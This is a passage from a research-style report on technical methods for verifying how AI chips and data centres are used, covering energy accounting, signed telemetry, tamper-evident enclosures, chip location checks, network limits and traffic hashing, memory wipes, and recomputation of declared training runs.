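So access alone cannot bring β down to 0.059. If an operator gave the verifier its code and data and let it observe the clock, β would fall to 0.34. The further reduction to 0.059 depends on what the verifier is willing to assume about the hidden work and the state of the chip.

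### From one chip to a data centre

Nobody has extended the formula to a whole site. The researchers measured single A100s using the chips' own energy counters, which they trusted as laboratory instruments. A meter outside the chips would also record the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supplies, and both would add to the uncertainty. An operator with many chips could choose how to divide the declared work among them, which would change how much time and unexplained energy each chip has left.

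As a rough illustration, if the single-chip figures applied to every chip at a site with 100,000 A100s, the site could hide 10^25 operations, the EU's compute threshold, in just over three days at a β of 1.16. It would need 11 days at 0.34 and about nine weeks at 0.059. Hiding 10^27 operations, roughly the scale of the largest known runs, would take ten and a half months at 1.16, three years at 0.34 and 17 years at 0.059. A verifier with the strongest combination of access and assumptions could make a secret frontier run impractical at such a site, but could still miss a run just over the EU's threshold.

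The calculation uses only total energy, so a verifier could learn more from the same meter by looking at how the power changes over time. Training that fits within the unexplained energy might still show its usual regular swings in power.

Baker and colleagues also suggest counting chip-hours instead of operations. The verifier would record how long each chip was active, then check how many of those hours matched the physical pattern expected from declared work. Any other active hours would need an explanation, however many operations they contained. This avoids converting energy into FLOP, but the time a calculation takes can depend on the data too. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports a single test on a B300 in which changing only the values in a multiplication cut the time by up to 39%. The verifier might again need the operator's data and clock speed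 to know how long the declared work should have taken.

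## Readings taken by the chips themselves

AI chips constantly measure their own power draw, temperature and activity. These readings, known as telemetry, contain no code, weights or training data, and collecting them barely slows the chips. They are good evidence of training if they are genuine, but an operator that owns the chips controls the software that reports them and could forge them. Some of the hardware that would prevent forgery could also let an outsider stop the chips.

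### One reading a second

A chip uses its built-in sensors to avoid overheating and to adjust its speed, so they run whether or not anyone collects the readings. Monitoring only has to copy a few of them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's connection to its server. They report no measurable slowdown.

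More detailed readings can slow a job down greatly. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier system, WAVE, which uses a debugging tool to identify types of inference and makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long (an overhead of 1,200–5,300%).

To test the nine low-overhead readings, the researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these recordings, 867 were of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers disguised the training in 421 of the training recordings.

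A simple rule based on the type of arithmetic would not have been enough, because 101 of the 286 non-training set-ups tested did about as many operations per byte of memory traffic as training does. The classifier, made of 400 decision trees, relies mainly on how the readings change over a 30-second window. It correctly labelled 98.2% of these windows as training or not training.

That figure covers ordinary and disguised work together, and the classifier had already learned from other recordings of the same disguises. A real operator might invent a new disguise, so Rahman and Tajdari grouped the disguises into 20 families and tested the classifier on each family after training it without that family's recordings. It detected 95.2% on average for the 18 families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier. An evader who could examine an earlier version of the classifier designed the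 other two, and including them lowered the average to 92.2%. The classifier detected only 42.6% in the hardest family.

The hardest family used single chips for a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small number of a model's parameters, which is far from a frontier training run. The classifier caught at least 99.6% in each of the four families that spread training over several chips, probably because traffic between chips is hard to disguise. But no test used more than eight chips, and the largest runs use more than 100,000. Rahman and Tajdari argue that hiding at that scale would be uneconomic, but they did not measure how much the disguises slowed training.

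The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows without training. At a site with 100,000 chips all running inference, about 3,000 would be wrongly flagged at any given moment. As with probes on individual chips, a verifier would have to wait until many chips were flagged at the same time, and a single unusual but harmless job running on thousands of chips could still trigger a false alarm. The recordings also left out inference that serves many users at once, which is the main work of many AI data centres.

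The method seems to transfer well between chip models. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate on undisguised work. But all nine were Nvidia chips, so the result may not hold for Google's or Huawei's.

### Who controls the readings

A cloud company could use such a classifier on its customers today because it controls the underlying system that collects the telemetry, even though customers control the programs running on the rented chips. Earlier proposals for monitoring through cloud companies relied on classifiers that nobody had systematically tested against disguised work, and this experiment begins that testing.

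An operator that owns its chips, however, controls the software between the chip and the verifier, so it could replace the real readings with invented ones or with a recording of permitted work. Even an accurate classifier would then be labeling false data. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest basis for on-chip metering against a hostile operator, because their designers intended them for debugging.

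A power meter outside the chip can expose some false readings. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket. During ordinary work, the two rose and fell almost watt for watt. Some of the disguises made the rest of the computer draw 180–230 watts, up from 68–80 watts during ordinary work, and only the wall meter measured this increase. Power is only one of the nine readings, so the verifier still needs a way to trust the others.

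### Signed readings and attestation

The basic remedy is a digital signature. The chip signs each reading with a secret key that never leaves it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the reading came from that chip and that nobody has changed it. The verifier also sends a new random number for the chip to include in each signed reading, so the operator cannot resubmit old readings.

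Altered software on a chip could sign false readings, so the verifier needs attestation as well as a signature. Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware about what it is or what it ran. When a chip with secure boot starts up, it checks that the manufacturer has approved its firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. It can then attest to the version it has loaded.

Nvidia's data-centre chips already support secure boot and attestation of the chip's identity. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would also need a protected route from the sensors to the signing key, a signed channel to the verifier, and attestation of the monitoring program. The obstacle is security, since signing nine numbers a second would take a negligible share of a chip's computing power.

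Some of this might be possible on existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says that several parts of an AI chip already contain small processors that could do this with new firmware. The chip would accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the manufacturer would have to help. The paper also warns that physical attacks can get unapproved firmware past secure boot on devices that lack protection against such attacks.

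### Trusted execution environments

Telemetry can show that a chip is probably training, but not which model or on what data. A trusted execution environment can provide evidence of both. It is a protected part of a processor that the machine's other software cannot read or alter. Some cloud companies use these environments to offer confidential computing.

Petrie and Aarne describe how it could produce a record of a training run. Keys built into the server's main processor and its AI chip sign a record of the software loaded at the start. A temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. The operator gives the full logs to an auditor, who checks them against the signatures. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were working on such systems in 2025.

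At that time, Nvidia offered confidential computing as an early release that worked within a single server but not across several, so it could not be used for large training runs. Its H100 could encrypt data travelling between the chip and the rest of the server, which added some delay. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would also protect the faster links between chips.

Encryption is the main threat to speed, because chips in a training run exchange so much data. Petrie and Aarne estimated its cost from the H100's specifications. Its links to neighbouring chips carry up to 900 billion bytes a second, encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 operations, and the chip can do 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second:

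(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%

Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its own memory would take about 11%, while encrypting only the slower connection to the server would take 0.5%. These are rough calculations, not measured slowdowns, and separate circuits could do the encryption without taking time from the chip. If the 3.4% came out of the chip's computing power, the loss at a $35 billion data centre would be worth about $1.2 billion.

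The signed record, like a company's own job log, cannot show work that was left out of it, and the operator could run other work outside the trusted environment. An auditor who reads the full logs also sees the developer's code and data, unless a trusted program checks the logs and reports only its conclusion.

Petrie and Aarne think this kind of software could be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They do not think it would withstand a sophisticated state with unrestricted physical access to the chips. Nvidia did not claim that its system could resist advanced physical tampering. Researchers also sometimes find that trusted environments have serious flaws, which an attacker can exploit without touching the hardware.

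### Sealing the hardware

An owner can open its own servers, so the verifier may want to enclose the chips. Breaking into a tamper-evident enclosure leaves signs that an inspector can find later, though the enclosure does not prevent the break-in. Inspectors use seals and cameras to detect tampering with nuclear material, and data centres usually have cameras already.

The enclosure can also protect the signing key. One design derives the key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall, so cutting through the wall destroys the key and the chip can no longer sign valid statements.

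IBM and others have for years sold small security processors in very secure enclosures. AI chips are harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall without giving an attacker a way in. Chips also fail, and repairing them means opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a sealed group can keep working after a few failures.

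They believe that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but do not know what this would cost per device. The cost matters because a large training run would require tampering with many devices. If an operator opened 1% of the enclosures at a site with 100,000 H100s, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one opened enclosure, provided the damage was recognisable. The 1,000 chips in the opened enclosures would need almost five months at 40% of their peak speed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Ansari argues for a similar standard, in which hardware must reveal tampering but need not prevent it.

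### Adding a guarantee processor

The most ambitious proposal combines a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second, much simpler processor that checks what the AI chip does (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*). In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. The guarantee processors on different chips exchange signed records of their parts of the job, combine them, and release only a conclusion, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. The verifier never sees the exact number, the code or the data.

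This comes close to the ideal instrument for arms control, which would report only whether each side is complying. But both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. An enclosure could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, and a majority vote would settle any disagreement between their results.

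No complete system exists. A prototype takes detailed power readings but does not control the chip's data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the full system to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, the sealed chips would displace the others between late 2030 and late 2034.

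Adding the device to existing servers would be quicker. The most promising place is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. A device there would monitor traffic between servers but might miss activity inside each server, and an operator could disconnect it more easily than a processor built into the chip.

Nobody has measured how much a guarantee processor would slow training. Ansari calls the overhead of passing all of a chip's data through such a processor an open engineering question. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally tolerate a 1–2% increase in costs, or 5% if regulation required it.

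### Checking where a chip is

Attestation can also help a verifier check that a chip has stayed where a registry lists it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the greatest possible distance is:

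distance = (speed of light × delay) / 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply six milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 900 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Slow equipment or a busy network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The server has to be fairly close to the chip, or ordinary delays will make the estimate too imprecise to be useful.

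The check works only if the secret key stays inside the chip and the chip has a network connection, which the most secure data centres may not allow. A chip that fails to reply might be in a smuggler's warehouse, or it might just be broken or switched off. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore recommends combining these checks with physical inspections. It predicts that the checks will produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

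This method has come closest to becoming law because of chip smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 in response to the smuggling. By 9 December 2026, the House of Representatives had included the act in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

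*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on controlled chips sent abroad within a year of enactment. Periodic audits at the buyer's site could count as such a mechanism, so the bill does not necessarily require signal checks. Rehman objects that a buyer could prepare for inspections held at predictable times.

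Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, might already do part of the job. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the bill's requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and its industry association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

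A location check helps monitor training by making it harder to move chips from a declared site to a hidden one. Even a perfect check would not show what a chip was computing.

### Could monitoring become a remote switch?

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator worried that the United States could use American chips to track Chinese companies or shut down their computers. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes Nvidia's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia also argued against adding such features, because hackers could exploit them too.

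The Chinese regulator's concern has some basis in the research on chip monitoring. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reliable location reports could be used to deactivate chips found in countries under export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats guarantee processors as a possible foundation for enforcing limits on training. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the guarantee processor could stop the AI chip unless the owner installed a firmware update every few months.

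Supporters of monitoring reply that a chip can help its owner prove something without giving anyone else control. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed software that would let owners show that their chips were not in China. CAIS Action Fund likewise stresses that companies would supply the proof under the Chip Security Act. It also says that the Act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring one. A manufacturer could still add a kill switch, and another law could require it.

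The reply is stronger for some designs than for others. A sensor that signs readings cannot stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne say that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past work, so the enclosure does not need to destroy the chip when someone opens it. But a guarantee processor that handles all of a chip's data could also block that data. Only its firmware would restrict it to verification, and whoever can approve new firmware can change that restriction.

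A guarantee processor in a chip's main data path could be used to stop the chip, but that position also makes its evidence more reliable. Petrie and Aarne note that an operator could more easily feed false data to a device outside that path. A rival state might therefore have to choose between weaker evidence and a device that could stop its chips. Petrie and colleagues would reduce this danger by requiring several states to approve any change to the rules, though they accept that such a global system would have "significant potential for abuse".

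Some of this danger exists without monitoring, because a chip that accepts only the manufacturer's firmware already leaves its owner dependent on the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne think that modified firmware could make existing chips require regular permission to keep running. Signed telemetry would add little to the manufacturer's power over the chip, although any new code could contain a security flaw.

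Customers are also under heavy pressure to provide voluntary proofs if the seller will not ship them more chips otherwise. This is still much milder than a remote switch, because the chips they already have keep working.

If owners could choose which chips to report on, they could leave out the ones doing secret training. To rule this out, a verifier needs an explanation for every registered chip that does not report. If owners could withhold readings without consequences, the readings they did share could support an honest company's claims about a particular run, but could not show that the company had no other run.

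## Monitoring and limiting data-centre networks

A large training run requires heavy traffic between chips, so a verifier can monitor or limit it at the network cables without relying on the chips' own reports. A network limit caps the speed at which groups of chips can exchange data, which makes large training runs impractically slow but leaves enough capacity for inference. A network tap records evidence of the traffic without changing it, so the verifier can later check whether the declared work would have produced that traffic. Network limits and taps both exist mainly as designs and small prototypes.

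### Why a slow network blocks training but not inference

The corrections that groups of chips combine at the end of each training cycle are known as gradients, and there is one for every weight. At two bytes each, the gradients of a model with a trillion weights come to 2 terabytes (trillion bytes), or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Suppose a verifier limits each group's connection to one gigabit (a billion bits) a second:

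(1.6 × 10^13) / 10^9 = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

Without the limit, a whole cycle might take 10 seconds. Training would therefore take about 1,600 times as long.

Inference needs far less. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from a company that is developing such limits, estimates that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can write about 100,000 tokens a second. At four bytes of text per token and eight bits per byte:

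100,000 × 4 × 8 = 3.2 × 10^6 bits per second

That is 3.2 megabits a second, about 0.3% of the limit. Incoming requests, formatting and encryption raise this to 40 to 50 megabits a second in the busier direction. In the company's worst case, a rack whose input is mostly images needs 240 to 480 megabits a second, still within the limit.

The verifier would slow only the links between groups of chips and leave the links within each group fast, because large models are spread over many chips even for inference, and those chips exchange intermediate results at very high speed. Lucid calls such a group a pod and would make each one just big enough to run the largest permitted model.

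### Tests on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. They rented two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and joined them with a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Software on each server counted the data passing between them and reported every 15 seconds.

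Traffic between the two servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second when they were used to train small language models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 3.7 billion. It averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, at least 100,000 times less, when they ran a finished model with 70 billion weights to answer text requests.

Other kinds of inference came closer to the proposed limit of one megabyte (8 megabits) a second. Generating one image every two seconds caused peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second. Video needed less, because each clip took so long to compute. A busy image service would produce images far faster, so the right limit depends on what a site is for.

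Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the verifier trusts. The server would confirm that the model is permitted and then pass it on at full speed.

Their results show a very large gap between ordinary training and ordinary inference, but only for small models on four chips, and production systems often spread inference over many more servers. They call the prototype "trivially spoofable" because the counting software ran on the operator's own machines. Counts from separate hardware would be harder to fake. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo Design built a working prototype in 2026 that limits traffic at each server tray, using programmable network cards called data processing units (DPUs).

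### Training that communicates rarely

The 4.4-hour calculation assumes that groups of chips exchange gradients in every cycle, but some training methods avoid this. The best known is DiLoCo, which researchers developed to train models across distant sites with slow connections. Each group trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 or 500 cycles before the groups combine their changes.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo with one exchange every 500 cycles, which cut the traffic for the whole run from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their alarm still detected the run because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, unlike the traffic from text inference.

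A limit would have worked less well than the alarm. At one megabyte a second, the DiLoCo run would have taken about 28 hours to move its 100 gigabytes. The ordinary training run, with no limit, would have moved its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half. The limit would have made the DiLoCo run roughly 20 times slower than unrestricted training, compared with 2,000 times slower for a run that exchanged gradients every cycle. The verifier would do best to use both the limit and alarms, since traffic that stayed at the limit for hours would set off the second alarm Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, which triggers at 2 gigabytes an hour.

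The objection is more serious for a looser limit. Lucid Computing cites INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion weights, whose developers reported cutting this kind of traffic about 400-fold. If the same saving were possible with a trillion weights, the exchange at one gigabit a second would average 40 seconds a cycle instead of 16,000. Training would then take about five times as long as normal, which a determined state might accept. With a limit of 50 megabits a second, it would take about 80 times as long as normal. By Lucid's figures, that is about the least that a rack serving only text would need, so the limit would rule out heavy use of images. It is also unclear how well the methods for cutting traffic work for the largest models.

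Lucid replies that DiLoCo needs each group to hold a complete copy of the model, and a pod would not have enough memory. Training takes several times as much memory as inference because the chips store other numbers alongside each weight. In Lucid's example, the largest permitted model has 6 trillion weights, and an operator secretly tries to train one with 60 trillion. That would take at least 480 terabytes of memory, while a 72-chip rack has 13.5 terabytes of the fastest kind. A single copy would therefore fill about 36 racks, which would have to exchange intermediate results over the slow links in every cycle.

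The company would also send each incoming request to a random pod, so that pods could not easily pass work to a chosen partner. It estimates that these measures together would make the secret run at least 350 times slower, and more probably 1,000 to 10,000 times slower.

These estimates come from an appendix that Lucid produced with Anthropic's Claude, and nobody has tested the design. They also depend on which pods sit behind each router. If the operator could decide this, the slowdown might be as little as 25-fold, so Lucid wants auditors to control the assignment and keep changing it.

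More importantly, the memory argument applies only to models much larger than the permitted ones. By Lucid's figures, a single rack has enough memory to train a model with about 1.7 trillion weights. One rack would need 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but many racks that occasionally exchanged weight updates could reach it much sooner. A network limit therefore protects better against a leap beyond today's largest models than against a secret run to train a smaller one.

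### Where to put a tap

A tap on an optical cable can be very simple. A glass splitter diverts part of the light to the verifier's equipment, and the rest continues to its destination without delay. This does not work on copper cables, where a tap must either read the electrical signal and resend it or copy the data inside a network switch, according to Cankaya in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Either approach needs help from the equipment's manufacturer, and Cankaya expects that production could not start for at least a year.

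Copper links are a problem for monitoring because they connect the chips that communicate most. Nvidia now links 72 chips in a rack with copper, and Google's largest groups contain more than 9,000 chips. Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one of Google's groups without sending any data through a tap on the network between groups.

Taps on the optical links inside a data centre could capture gradients directly, which would be strong evidence of training. But this traffic is far too large to store, so the verifier would have to sample it randomly. Cankaya estimates the cost at 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's total, depending on which links the verifier taps.

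Tapping the cables that leave the building is much cheaper. Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 H100s sends out less than one gigabit a second when serving a chatbot, and that a site with 200,000 chips sends out about 600 gigabits a second. Even if traffic were 100 times higher, the equipment would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the cost of xAI's first Colossus site.

### Fingerprints and later challenges

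*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the verifier keep only fingerprints of the traffic, to protect the secrets of the operator and its customers.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short number calculated from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data, or find different data that gives the same hash. Once the verifier has the hash, the operator cannot change its records without the mismatch showing.

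Under this scheme, all traffic in and out of the site passes through taps that hash it and send the hashes to the verifier. Both sides record the time. The operator has to store the original data and a record of which requests and answers went into each hash.

Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the operator for the matching data. The operator sends it to a sealed verification facility, which hashes it again. If the two hashes agree, this is the data that crossed the cable, and the facility can re-run the computation to check that the declared model produced it. The verifier needs to check only a small sample. If one record in a thousand were false, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic the site handled.

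Hashing only the contents of network traffic would miss messages that an operator could hide in the packets' addresses, counters and other technical fields, or in their exact timing. Cankaya and colleagues therefore design a "Secure Gateway Device" that overwrites these fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

Some of the fields must be unpredictable, or hackers could hijack the connections. If either side chose the values alone, it could hide messages in them. The two sides therefore generate the values together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them.

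The gateway also avoids the need for rival states to trust the same chip, as they would have to with guarantee processors. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier, so the operator can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the gateway sent nothing else. The verifier can likewise watch the parts that the operator controls.

Storing a data centre's outgoing data is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips streaming answers at full capacity would send out 1,260 petabytes a year, which would take about €22.5 million worth of hard disks to store. That is under 1% of the cost of such a site. The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that the operator stores about 200 bytes of packaging with every token and compresses nothing.

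Nobody has built the gateway yet. The researchers' software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while the site in their storage estimate would send about 320 gigabits a second. Other teams have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits a second, but those were designed for settings where everyone involved trusts them. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

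### What the verifier does and does not learn

From day to day, the verifier receives only hashes and their timestamps. These show roughly how busy the site is, but not what anyone wrote.

This protection fails if each hash covers too little. If a hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together.

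A challenge exposes the data to the sealed facility but not directly to the verifier, so the operator has to trust the facility to keep the data secret. The scheme removes the need for a mutually trusted chip in the gateway, but both parties still have to trust the facility where the checking happens.

The hashes do not reveal what the chips are computing, so an operator could still secretly train a model inside the building. The taps at the edge are meant to stop the operator from getting the results out. If the operator used the secret model to answer requests from outside, the answers would pass through the gateway, and a challenge should show that no declared model had produced them.

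The operator might also try to smuggle out the weights. Cankaya and colleagues find that the largest remaining leak is in the models' answers, because re-running a model does not always give the same output and the small differences could carry information. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second through its answers, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Closing this leak depends on making inference exactly reproducible. The design does not restrict hidden messages coming into the site. It also assumes that the tapped cables are the only way out, so inspectors would have to rule out radio transmitters and signals sent over the power lines.

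### Hashing at full speed

The hashing equipment has to process packets as fast as the cable carries them, because it cannot record packets it drops. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests on a 400-gigabit link in which a server with a 32-core processor hashed traffic from a second machine.

The faster hash functions kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes, the usual maximum on an Ethernet network, and did so more easily at the 4,096 and 9,000 bytes that AI data centres often use internally. None kept up when packets were 512 bytes or smaller. This could matter at the edge of a site, where a chatbot's answer may travel one token at a time in packets of around 200 bytes.

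The choice of hash function is also difficult. The two fastest, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key and protect against forgery only by people who do not have it. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator would need the key, because it has to recalculate the hashes to check what the verifier receives. With the key, the operator might be able to find different data with the same hash. BLAKE3 needs no secret key, but it kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes.

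Amodo also tried Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU, which would take up much less space than a server. Its built-in encryption hardware reached only 162 gigabits a second, because the data had to pass through the card's memory twice.

These results are good enough for taps at the edge. Even with Cankaya's hundredfold allowance, a site with 200,000 chips would need the equivalent of 150 such links, so 150 servers might be enough if the packets were large enough. The results fall short for the internal network, where Amodo considers a server on each of 10,000 or more links unlikely to be acceptable. It thinks some verification plans will need custom chips or FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Stock exchanges already use FPGA taps to record trades.

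### Wiping the memory

If the verifier could regularly erase all the memory in a group of chips and allow only approved models back in, any secret training progress stored there would be lost. This would be particularly useful against methods like DiLoCo, in which each group accumulates its own changes to the model for a long time before sharing them.

A wipe works only if the network limit stops a group from sending out those changes first. At one gigabit a second, a group could send out 2 terabytes in 4.4 hours, so a daily wipe would achieve little. At 50 megabits a second, the same transfer would take almost four days.

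The operator also has to prove that it erased the memory, and *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo Design, describes a way to do this without the verifier having to trust the operator's machines. The verifier sends a starting number, which the machine uses to calculate enough meaningless data to fill all its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A machine that had kept something else in that space could not recalculate the missing data in time.

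The data must therefore be slow to recalculate. Each value is a hash of several earlier ones, so nobody can calculate it without first calculating those values. Amodo's server processor could calculate 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in a millisecond. In the test, the data was arranged so that recreating any value the verifier might ask for would take at least 65,536 hashes.

This protection makes the wipe slow, because the machine has to calculate many intermediate values and then discard them. The first version would have taken 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes (about 140 billion bytes). Dividing the memory into smaller blocks and filling them in parallel made it much faster. Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, based on scaling up measurements from a server with H200 chips.

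That figure doesn't include the disks. Amodo's test drive was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed to an average of about 160 once its fast cache was full. Writing to all 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 tray could take more than 24 hours.

Wiping is among the most disruptive steps a verifier could ask for, because the chips cannot do any other work while it happens. Machines that can exchange data must also all be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move data between them. Wiping for 43 minutes a day would take up 3% of a site's working time, worth about $1 billion at a $35 billion data centre. A 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14%.

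The site would also need time to restart its software and reload its models. Loading a one-terabyte model through a one-gigabit-per-second limit would take more than two hours, longer than the wipe. Keeping the disks outside the pods and allowing fast loading of approved weights would reduce the delay, but both would require changes to the data centre. Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in other equipment, such as network switches.

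### The burden on the operator

A network limit forces larger changes to developers' work than a tap does. Under Lucid Computing's design, a pod can only answer requests. If a model needs to search the web or run code, a machine outside the pod has to do it and send the result back as a new request. Because the router chooses pods at random, that request will usually reach a pod that has not seen the conversation and has to process it from the beginning. Lucid expects the most disruption to debugging, fine-tuning and research. A developer with permission to train would need a separate cluster without the limit, and the verifier would have to monitor that cluster another way.

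A passive tap changes nothing about how the chips work, so it suits sites where training is allowed. The gateway, by contrast, delays packets by perhaps 10 milliseconds, which chatbot users would not notice. They would notice a breakdown, which could also reduce the operator's revenue. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips earns about $100,000 a day from the answers it sends out.

The limit protects secrets much better than the tap. The verifier needs only to know how much data crosses each link, and the data can be encrypted. The tap reveals little at first, but the operator must keep a complete record of its traffic, including customers' conversations, and produce any part of it on demand. The archive would be valuable to anyone who broke into it, and Cankaya notes that the law on keeping such data will vary from case to case. A company might accept these requirements from its own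 government, but a rival state would be handing over samples of its most sensitive work to a facility it might not trust.

Both methods need substantial physical access. Lucid would have inspectors open the servers to look for undeclared network devices, especially wireless ones, and then rely on cameras, sealed enclosures and surprise visits. Taps at the edge need equipment in fewer places, but inspectors still have to confirm that no other cable or transmitter connects the chips to the outside.

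A limiter or a gateway, unlike an optical splitter, would let whoever controls its settings block the site's traffic. Lucid suggests that each side could build its own limiter and install the two in series. Neither side could then loosen the limit alone, but either could still block the site's traffic.

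## Re-running samples of the declared work

In recomputation, the verifier runs a sample of the declared work again and checks that it gives the declared result. A match shows that the declared computation would produce the declared model. Power traces, chip readings and network fingerprints can't show this, although they can show that something about a declaration is wrong. Recomputation can also confirm which code a developer ran, on what data and with how many operations. It requires the developer's code, data and weights, so much of the research is on ways to check the work without the developer handing those over.

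### Shavit's design

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a complete system around this idea. It is meant to give governments high confidence that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. It is also meant to leave consumer devices alone and keep developers' models, data and settings confidential.

In his design, firmware on each AI chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory and stores it for an inspector to read later. The fingerprint is a hash, like the fingerprints of network traffic, so it does not reveal the weights. The developer keeps a training transcript, a record of the run with periodic snapshots of the weights and enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Governments keep a registry of chips to prevent large hidden stocks.

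An inspector then picks chips at random and reads their fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the developer has to supply weights that produce it and show where in a transcript the chip held them. The verifier re-runs that segment of the training from one snapshot and checks that it arrives at the next. If a fingerprint matches nothing in any transcript, the chip has done undeclared work.

The inspector needs both records because a transcript, like a company's job log, can leave out a run, and the fingerprints alone would show only that a chip had held some set of weights. The weights on chips that serve customers are easier to account for than those on chips used for training, because they should match a declared model.

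The design depends on firmware that the operator cannot alter. A verifier that cannot be sure of this might instead sample from fingerprints of network traffic.

### How many checks are enough

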